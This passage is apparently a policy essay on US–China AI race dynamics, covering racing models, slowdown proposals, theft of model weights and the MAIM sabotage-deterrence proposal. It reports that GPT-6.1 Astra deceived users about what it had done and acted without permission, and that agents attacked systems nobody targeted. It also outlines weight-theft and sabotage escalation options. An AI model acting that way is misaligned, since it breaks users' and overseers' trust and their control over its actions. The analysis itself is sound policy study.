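Going first is less attractive if the loser gets something. In Tan's model the suicide region disappears once the loser's share reaches

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

which is about 48 percent in the example. At that share, neither state deploys until doing so is worthwhile for the two of them together. Smaller shares shrink the region without closing it. A safer technology needs less sharing: at π = 0.99 a share of 25 percent is enough.

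Tan mentions windfall clauses, which are advance promises to share AI profits, as a possible method. Between states, such a promise would face the commitment problem, with up to half of the prize at stake.

Tan also considers a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. Removing the region completely would require a deposit of twice *D*, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still help, but someone has to hold the money and judge the certificate. Governments can do this when the developers are companies, but nobody can when the developer is the United States or China.

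Monitoring has a more mixed effect. If a state can see that its rival is years away, it can stop worrying about being overtaken and spend the time on safety. If it sees that the rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unfinished system rather than lose. In Tan's account, verification therefore eases the pressure to rush for most of the race but increases it at the end, unless the loser can also count on a share. Armstrong's formula *s* = Δ/*e* similarly implies that a visible gap gives the leader time for safety work only if the gap is large.

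### Where the assumptions are weak

Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. In the example, if neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than leading (−30) or following (−100). Throughout the suicide region, the states therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so but races if it doubts the other. Tan's conclusion that voluntary agreements won't work is too strong within the region, because reliable evidence of restraint could be enough to make them work. The conclusion is more convincing above it. At *V* = 200, the leader expects to gain 50, so each state would be tempted to deploy even if it were sure the other would not, although together they would lose 50.

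The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful, because a rival may soon reach the same results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in cryptography. If a laggard in Tan's example could expect 45 percent of the prize just by catching up, it would prefer to wait, even without a treaty. Patell and Guest's doubts about a decisive strategic advantage also count against this assumption. But a frightened government may still expect a share close to zero.

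Equal risk is plausible for a disaster that kills everyone, but a smaller accident would probably do most harm to whoever caused it. If the leader loses 500 from a failed deployment and the follower only 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 20, so waiting is better. States would then have the ordinary reason to be careful, since they would suffer most from their own mistakes.

Both models also treat each team as a single rational decision-maker. A real government contains people who disagree about the danger and who personally gain or lose from a delay. These people can increase the danger, as when an ambitious official hides a bad test result, or reduce it, as when an engineer refuses to approve a launch.

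### Slowing down without falling behind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He was responding to two developments that year. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by limits agreed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

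Amodei would slow American companies by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if the United States had a two-year lead, it might spend six months of it on safety. The leader in Armstrong's model does much the same when it uses its lead to take precautions. Amodei also expects the Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and that belief produces Tan's saviour premium.

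Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but doubts that a better model is enough for military dominance, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. Bauschard's more worrying objection is that China might see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

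Neither racing model captures this objection, because in both a team that falls behind can only speed up or give up. In Fearon's model it can also fight. The lead that gives Amodei time for safety work could therefore also give Beijing a reason to attack. Amodei's policy makes most sense if the lead is large enough to allow careful work but too small to frighten China, and nobody knows whether such a lead exists.

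Another critic, Leavy (2026), thinks the plan gives up too much, as the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks it gives up too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland calls for a pause and a serious attempt at a deal with China, because many years of slowdown are necessary in Lifland's view, far more than the American lead allows.

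This disagreement depends on how much safety measures slow developers down. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the burden of OpenAI's new monitoring higher, at about 20 percent extra computing. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much better model may help build its successors, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A leader could accept burdens of this size and stay ahead, but several years of slowdown would use up any lead the United States now has.

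### What companies did in 2026

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal). But in alignment tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

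A company in close competition gave up a more capable product because its own researchers objected, which is evidence against the idea that rivals always rush. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had also recently paused development on other models over similar worries. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster, will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. But after the summer's incident, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

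The example is weaker than it looks because a company whose AI deceives customers can lose those customers and face lawsuits, while its competitors gain. In Tan's terms, OpenAI already faced some private liability, so the risk did not cancel out. By contrast, a government using a secret system against a foreign rival has no customers to lose and little to fear from courts.

OpenAI had withheld one model from the public, which is much easier than agreeing to fall behind, and it kept racing in other ways. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls this pace "breakneck speed". Zeff reports that the company would turn to making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

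Competitors also cooperated to some extent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators similar access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A company in front can more easily recommend a slower pace, but OpenAI was behind by Karpf's account and still matched the offer of access. Letting in outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead, so OpenAI's promise is only modest evidence that rivals will restrain themselves.

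In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause and admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's strategy is to lead commercially so that other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that leading also pushes those companies to race towards superintelligence. To slow itself a little, Anthropic has delayed one large training run by six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using new models for AI research. Lifland estimates that the delayed run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would put off the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

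### If the prize cannot act

Armstrong and Tan are both concerned with accidents, and many people expect an AI that only answers questions to have fewer of them. Of GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, acting without permission would hardly arise in an advisor, but deception would. A deceptive answer about weapons or strategy could do great harm if few people were able to check it.

If an advisor were perfectly safe, Tan's suicide region would vanish because there would be no disaster to expect, but states would still have reason to race. With π = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the advantage of going first over following rises from 70 to 90. In Tan's model, the follower gets nothing, which leaves it no worse off than before anyone had AGI. A state that expected a rival's advisor to leave it weaker than it is today would lose more by coming second, so it would have even more reason to hurry.

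An advisor that is partly safe by default may make the race more dangerous than one that is not safe by default at all. Suppose an advisor has a one-in-three chance of working as intended even if its builders take no precautions, and that this chance rises steadily to certainty as they take more. In Armstrong's model with two ignorant teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the teams then take no precautions, because precautions add less safety than before while speed is worth just as much. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. In this example, an advisor makes the race safer only if it would work more than half the time without any precautions. The numbers are illustrative, but people who believe that an advisor is safe by design will probably check it less, which will leave them less prepared if they are wrong.

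To save time, a government in a close race could also let its advisor go beyond answering questions and run experiments, operate computers or direct machines without waiting for approval. Each of these powers would bring back some of the accident risk that the question-and-answer design was meant to prevent, and the argument for granting it would be strongest when the rival was close.

Security is another precaution that takes time. Strict controls on who can reach the weights slow down the researchers who work with them every day, so a team that wants to finish first has a reason to relax those controls. A thief may then steal the weights, even if the team wins the race.

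## Stealing the model's weights

A government that falls behind in the race could try to steal the winner's advisor, because the expensive part is a file containing the model's weights. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that trillions of dollars of investment give no lead if a rival can steal that file.

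Theft is more tempting than a strike or a crash programme. Bombing a data centre may start a war, and it leaves the attacker without an advisor of its own. A crash programme takes years and may fail. A successful thief gets a copy of the advisor almost at once, and the owner may never notice because the original is still in place. If the owner does notice, it is still unlikely to go to war, since governments usually respond to espionage with arrests, expulsions and sanctions.

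A state that cannot buy access to a model has another reason to steal it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive to an American AI company, ostensibly because a powerful model posed cybersecurity risks if everyone could use it. Foreign governments that had planned to rely on American models now know that Washington can restrict access to them.

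### Weights, methods and answers

Stealing the weights gives a thief the finished model. A thief can also steal the methods that produced it, which the American research organisation RAND calls "algorithmic insights" in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). RAND considers these much harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a spy can pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. But a thief who has only the methods must still train a model, much as Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to make plutonium.

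Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A developer can collect the answers without a break-in by using ordinary customer accounts, though this usually violates the terms of service. The resulting imitation is often weaker than the original.

A rival that can ask an advisor questions may not need to steal its weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to selected companies and non-profits because of its hacking abilities. A foreign agent with similar access to an advisor could ask it how to break a cipher. The agent might also learn what the owner had been asking, which could reveal the owner's plans.

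### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual starting point for discussing weight theft. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. It also defines five security levels (SLs), each describing a system that would probably stop attackers of the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
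|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

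A government that expected a rival's advisor to dominate it would presumably make stealing the advisor a top priority, so only SL5, the level that protects against the most capable states, would be adequate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, citing Nevo and colleagues, that such protection could take many years to build.

### Where the laboratories stand

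The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others had made no public commitment. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, since a skilled thief may leave no trace and a company may not disclose a theft it detects. In 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. According to Digital Trends, the company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI. It believed that the hacker was a private individual and had not reached its core systems.

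*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes much further, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. That is plausible, since these laboratories have so much that China would want, but having an informant in a company is much easier than stealing a copy of its best model.

Anthropic has openly declined to aim for the highest level of protection for now. When it weakened its safety commitments in 2026, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which seemed incompatible with developing AI quickly. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, which quotes the remark, accepts that the tradeoff is real but argues that American companies have favored speed too much.

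Former OpenAI employees describe a similar choice. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), staff began warning about security before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. Some of them concluded that their managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" even when the threat comes from America's main adversaries. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

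One reason for the change was a break-in the month before. In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to help them take control of OpenAI employees' accounts. They reached the company's main private code repository and proposed one harmless change to prove they had access. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they then stopped, without examining the source code, and that OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the discovery. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours. The researchers believed they could also have reached employees' emails and internal messages, but did not test this.

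Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). It did not contain the weights, and OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under stricter controls. The break-in is therefore better evidence that a rival could steal methods than that it could steal a finished advisor.

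It also raises a problem for RAND's scale, which measures attackers in people, months and dollars. Three people working for three days is a much smaller operation than the one SL3 should stop, which is ten people working for months. The comparison is loose, because the three were skilled specialists and RAND designed these levels for weights rather than code. But if AI lets small teams do the work of large ones, a laboratory could keep every safeguard it has and still become less secure. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, points out that AI also helps defenders find and fix their weaknesses, if they act quickly.

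Better software does little to stop insiders who have authorized access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts insiders among the most serious risks for weight theft and warns that states are recruiting them and getting agents hired for remote jobs under false pretences. In October 2026 American agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also accuses him of searching for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. The allegations are unproven and concern conversations and documents rather than weights.

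### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models and have asked the US government to help stop it. In August 2026 Transformer described new research on a flaw that exposed the full reasoning that advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write out before they answer. The companies had tried to hide this reasoning because a model trained on it learns much more than one trained on final answers alone. They had known about the flaw since May and had not fixed it.

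The researchers also found signs that Chinese developers had used such reasoning to improve two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, though they called this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley in June by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

It is hard to say how much of this progress came from distillation. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it benefits if people accept this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, distillation mainly helps a laboratory follow closely, because a model that learns only from another model's answers is unlikely to get far ahead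 of it.

A government could prevent distillation of a secret advisor by not letting outsiders query it. The advisor's weights might also be somewhat safer, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says a model used only inside a company is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. A rival would then need an insider or a break-in, both of which are harder to arrange than a customer account.

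### Whether theft would calm a crisis

Theft could prevent a war by removing the reason for it. In the first section's worked example, a state attacks because a rival's advisor would cut its later chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1. If it can steal a copy of the advisor that keeps its chance at 0.5, it has no reason to attack.

The possibility of theft can have this effect before anyone steals anything. In that example, under the harsher of the two assumptions about later bargaining, attack becomes the better choice once the rival's chance of having the advisor to itself exceeds one in six. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of building the advisor first, a state that expects at least a two-thirds chance of stealing a copy will prefer to wait. If the rival is certain to succeed, the state needs to be about 83 percent confident that its spies can steal one. It can be less confident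 if it has time to try theft and still attack should the theft fail. Very good security could therefore make an attack more likely by removing the declining state's easiest alternative.

This argument covers only the thief's fears. A leader that discovers a theft, or expects one soon, becomes the declining power itself. It may be tempted to use its advantage before losing it, as some Americans wanted to do with the atomic monopoly.

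An undiscovered theft is dangerous in a different way, because parity calms both sides only if both know about it. The thief must hide its success to keep its access, so the leader goes on believing that it is ahead. The leader may then make demands that only a much weaker state would accept, and the thief, knowing that the two are level, will refuse. This case fits Fearon's other main explanation for war, private information about strength.

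A government that obtains an advisor through spying alone will probably try to steal the next version too, and other governments may do the same. If it guards its copy badly, someone else may steal that copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who steal a model may run it without any of its safeguards, and they lack companies' legal and commercial reasons to use it carefully.

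### The lost safety margin

Suppose a leader finishes training an advisor twelve months before its rival could match it, and plans to spend the whole year testing it before relying on it. If the rival copies the weights at month six and can use them immediately, the leader loses its lead after six months of testing instead of twelve. If the rival needs two months to get its copy working, the leader has eight. The leader can keep testing after that, but only by letting its rival use the advisor first.

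If the leader knows about the theft, it will be tempted to skip the remaining tests. If it doesn't know, it will keep testing until month twelve while its rival already uses the same half-tested model. Leaders who planned to be most careful therefore lose the most from a theft. Amodei suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. The same proportion of a twelve-month lead is three months, so that work would have ended well before the theft.

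A leader that expects theft may cut its precautions from the start. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that counts on keeping only half of a 0.6 lead over a bitter enemy halves its safety level, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. Their model does not include theft, so this only roughly illustrates how weak security can make a race more dangerous even if nobody steals anything.

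The leader could instead protect its lead by becoming more secretive. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them. *AI Security Priorities* discusses extending government security clearances, or parts of the vetting behind them, to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. These measures would make theft harder, but they could also leave fewer people who could notice that a model is unsafe and object, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They would also hide more from the rival and make any later inspection harder.

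Theft probably lowers the risk that a frightened rival with few other options will attack just before an advisor arrives, but it makes accidents and misjudgements more likely afterwards. A government that considers war the greater danger might reasonably tolerate some spying, though it could hardly say so in public, and no company would agree to have its model stolen.

### What a thief still lacks

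A stolen advisor needs chips to run on. If the owner can run 100,000 copies at once and the thief only 5,000, the thief gets work done at a twentieth of the speed. That would be a severe disadvantage for a system of agents meant to replace a large workforce. It matters less for an advisor, because a government may have only a few hundred questions that could change the balance of power. But some of those questions, such as how to find submarines in the open ocean, might each take an enormous amount of computing, and the owner would get those answers much sooner.

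The thief's copy also stays the same while the owner builds a better model. To keep up, the thief must steal again or learn to improve its copy, which requires the training methods and a great many chips as well as the weights. A single theft may therefore keep the thief level with the owner for only a few months.

Finally, the thief has to be able to act on the advice. China has the engineers and factories to build much of what an advisor might design, so a shortage of chips would probably hold it back more. A small, rich state might have the opposite problem, with plenty of chips but no shipyards or weapons industry. Breaking a cipher with the advisor's help would take only a small team, so almost any thief could do it, but using the results too freely could reveal the theft. In the Second World War, British commanders sometimes did not act on decrypted German messages so that the Germans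 would not change their codes.

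## Threatening sabotage: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

An intruder who can copy a model's weights can often corrupt them too, so a state that can neither match nor steal a rival's advisor might try to ruin it. Fear of such attacks could keep the peace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state bids for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

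### From fear to deterrence

A rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI itself may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Other states have reason to fear for their survival in both cases, so they don't need to work out which is more likely before they act.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) attribute the fear of domination less to any particular weapon than to a rival's ability to invent and field new ones faster than anyone else. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

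A small lead would be less frightening than a decisive one. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough to start an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. The first country to manage this might leave the others far behind. It would also be supervising its systems least when they were changing fastest, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even its allies to worry.

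A powerful state that fears a rival's AI also has ways to disrupt it. Training an advanced model takes billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they could start sabotaging AI projects without a new doctrine.

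If all this is true, a government that bids for dominance should expect to lose its investment, and it may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this already described the position of the AI powers in 2025. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Substack newsletter AGI Strategy, points out that they were making both a prediction and a recommendation. They expected threats of sabotage to stop any country from building superintelligence alone, and they wanted governments to make those threats more orderly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore treats the proposal as a mutual slowdown rather than a form of racing.

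The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks its rival's AI project before it is finished. In Tan's model, the loser of an AGI race cannot credibly threaten to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM works only if each side can keep crippling the other's projects.

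### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which a hacker or a blackmailed insider tampers with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If quiet methods fail, a state can use cyberattacks that the victim is bound to notice, for example against cooling systems or power plants. The last steps are missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and then wider hostilities.

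Delaney's escalation ladder for China includes more extreme steps, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables or blow up data centres, assassinating leading researchers, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, since a developer that expects sabotage from somebody has reason to hold back. But the developer does have to know that it was sabotaged. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the best covert attack may be mistaken for an ordinary failure and delay the developer without deterring it.

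To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would make missiles less necessary. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and governments would keep advanced chips away from rogue states. Inspections would help attackers spare data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

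This last measure conflicts with the usual advice on security. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should not want American laboratories to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. With weaker security, China could see what the laboratories were doing and could stop a project by hacking instead of using missiles. But weaker security would also make the model easier for China or anyone else to steal.

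### Where the line is

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal for RAND soon after it appeared. One of their complaints, in Mazarr's later summary, is that no obvious threshold exists at which to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. (The others are that the threat is credible in both capability and will, that it outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and that the rival responds to costs and benefits.)

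Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line that rivals must not cross, but they say deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words like "reasonable". If talks fail to make a line clear, a first, mild act of sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed one.

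These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but they are less convincing evidence that it can be vague about what would trigger that response. MIRI uses the American position on Taiwan. Washington does not say what it would do about a large-scale invasion, but everybody would recognise one. Automated research has no equally obvious sign. Amodei said in 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a company can hand a little more of the work to AI each month. Delaney calls this salami-slicing and warns that it might never give China an occasion to act.

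Delaney offers a better example of a vague trigger. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because NATO can see the aircraft on radar.

### Reading the rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold's guest essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

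Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one rival project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm over 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would raise 17 alarms, 9 of them false. A state that sabotaged at every alarm would hit more harmless projects than dangerous ones and still miss 2 of the 10 real bids.

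Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they attribute the danger to the race itself. They argue that states would misjudge each other and lash out even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least includes inspections. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

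They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a doctrine affects what officials do with an ambiguous report. If both governments have announced that they will sabotage threatening projects, an analyst who is 50 percent sure that a project is threatening already has a plan to recommend. Rehman and colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Inspections would reduce this danger, but governments would have to agree on them before a crisis.

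### Hidden, scattered and hardened projects

A developer could move its chips into hardened underground sites or split a training run among many data centres. Rehman and colleagues think that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A developer that completed its superintelligence before an attack could also use it to block the attack.

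Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that compute is still concentrated and hard to protect. Hiding or hardening it takes time and money that a developer would rather spend on research, so the threat of sabotage slows the developer even if nobody carries it out. They also think that a developer that hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions and gives other states better grounds for acting.

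The point about cost holds as long as advanced training needs enormous sites. The point about intentions is much weaker, because a company that fears thieves would take many of the same precautions as a government planning to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, which would leave states with the more violent options.

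Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect a surprise attack to succeed, an approach Hendrycks and Khoja discourage. The country would also keep level with rivals in AI, watch foreign projects closely and offer reassurances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Once in place, such protection makes an attack less tempting, but while it is being built, a frightened rival may think it is losing its last chance to attack.

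### What delay is worth

Sabotage rarely destroys knowledge, so the victim can rebuild. Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *g* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, compared with holding back. Let *k* be what it loses if sabotage succeeds, again compared with holding back, and let *m* be the chance that sabotage succeeds. Trying is worthwhile if

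(1 − *m*)*g* > *mk*.

If *k* is zero, as the objection implies, the threat deters only if sabotage is certain to work. With *g* = 5, sabotage has to work more than 83 percent of the time if *k* = 1, and more than half the time if *k* = 5.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats aimed at recursion could push developers towards safer methods, and defending against sabotage would slow them down. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this gives states some years to set up a more verifiable arrangement. Delay could also help a rival catch up. If a leader is 12 months ahead and each attack delays it by 6, two attacks remove the lead, provided the attacker's own project keeps going. But Delaney thinks China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and that it would do better to offer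 a mutual slowdown.

The formula also shows why the threat is hard to strengthen. Better security lowers *m*, so the attacker must raise *k* by threatening to destroy more than the project, which makes war more likely.

### Sabotage and war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the attempt to dominate everyone with superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider escalation among rational states unavoidable without cooperation, so they think it is better to have an escalation ladder on which each side can stop and talk.

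This reply would be more persuasive if both sides agreed on who had started the conflict. An American president who believed a damaged data centre was used for medical research and office software would see the damage as an unprovoked attack on the United States. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may do more damage, and look more aggressive, than the attacker intended. A crisis over Taiwan could make matters worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the fighting had begun.

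Assuming the United States is in the lead, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, Delaney puts the chance that China will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months at about 60 percent, and the chance that the United States will then back down also at about 60 percent. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds. The estimates are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the result would be 51 percent, and at 50 percent each it would be 12.5 percent.

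Mazarr is more doubtful about the first step. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will probably emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see a gradual contest. The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 fit uneven progress better than gradual progress. Several such surprises might lead a government to worry about a sudden defeat even if progress in most fields is slow.

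### The sabotage game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result worse for both. Cooperation brings the highest growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The numbers in this table are illustrative and not Root's. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

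| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by sabotaging and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs. Both sabotage and get 2, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

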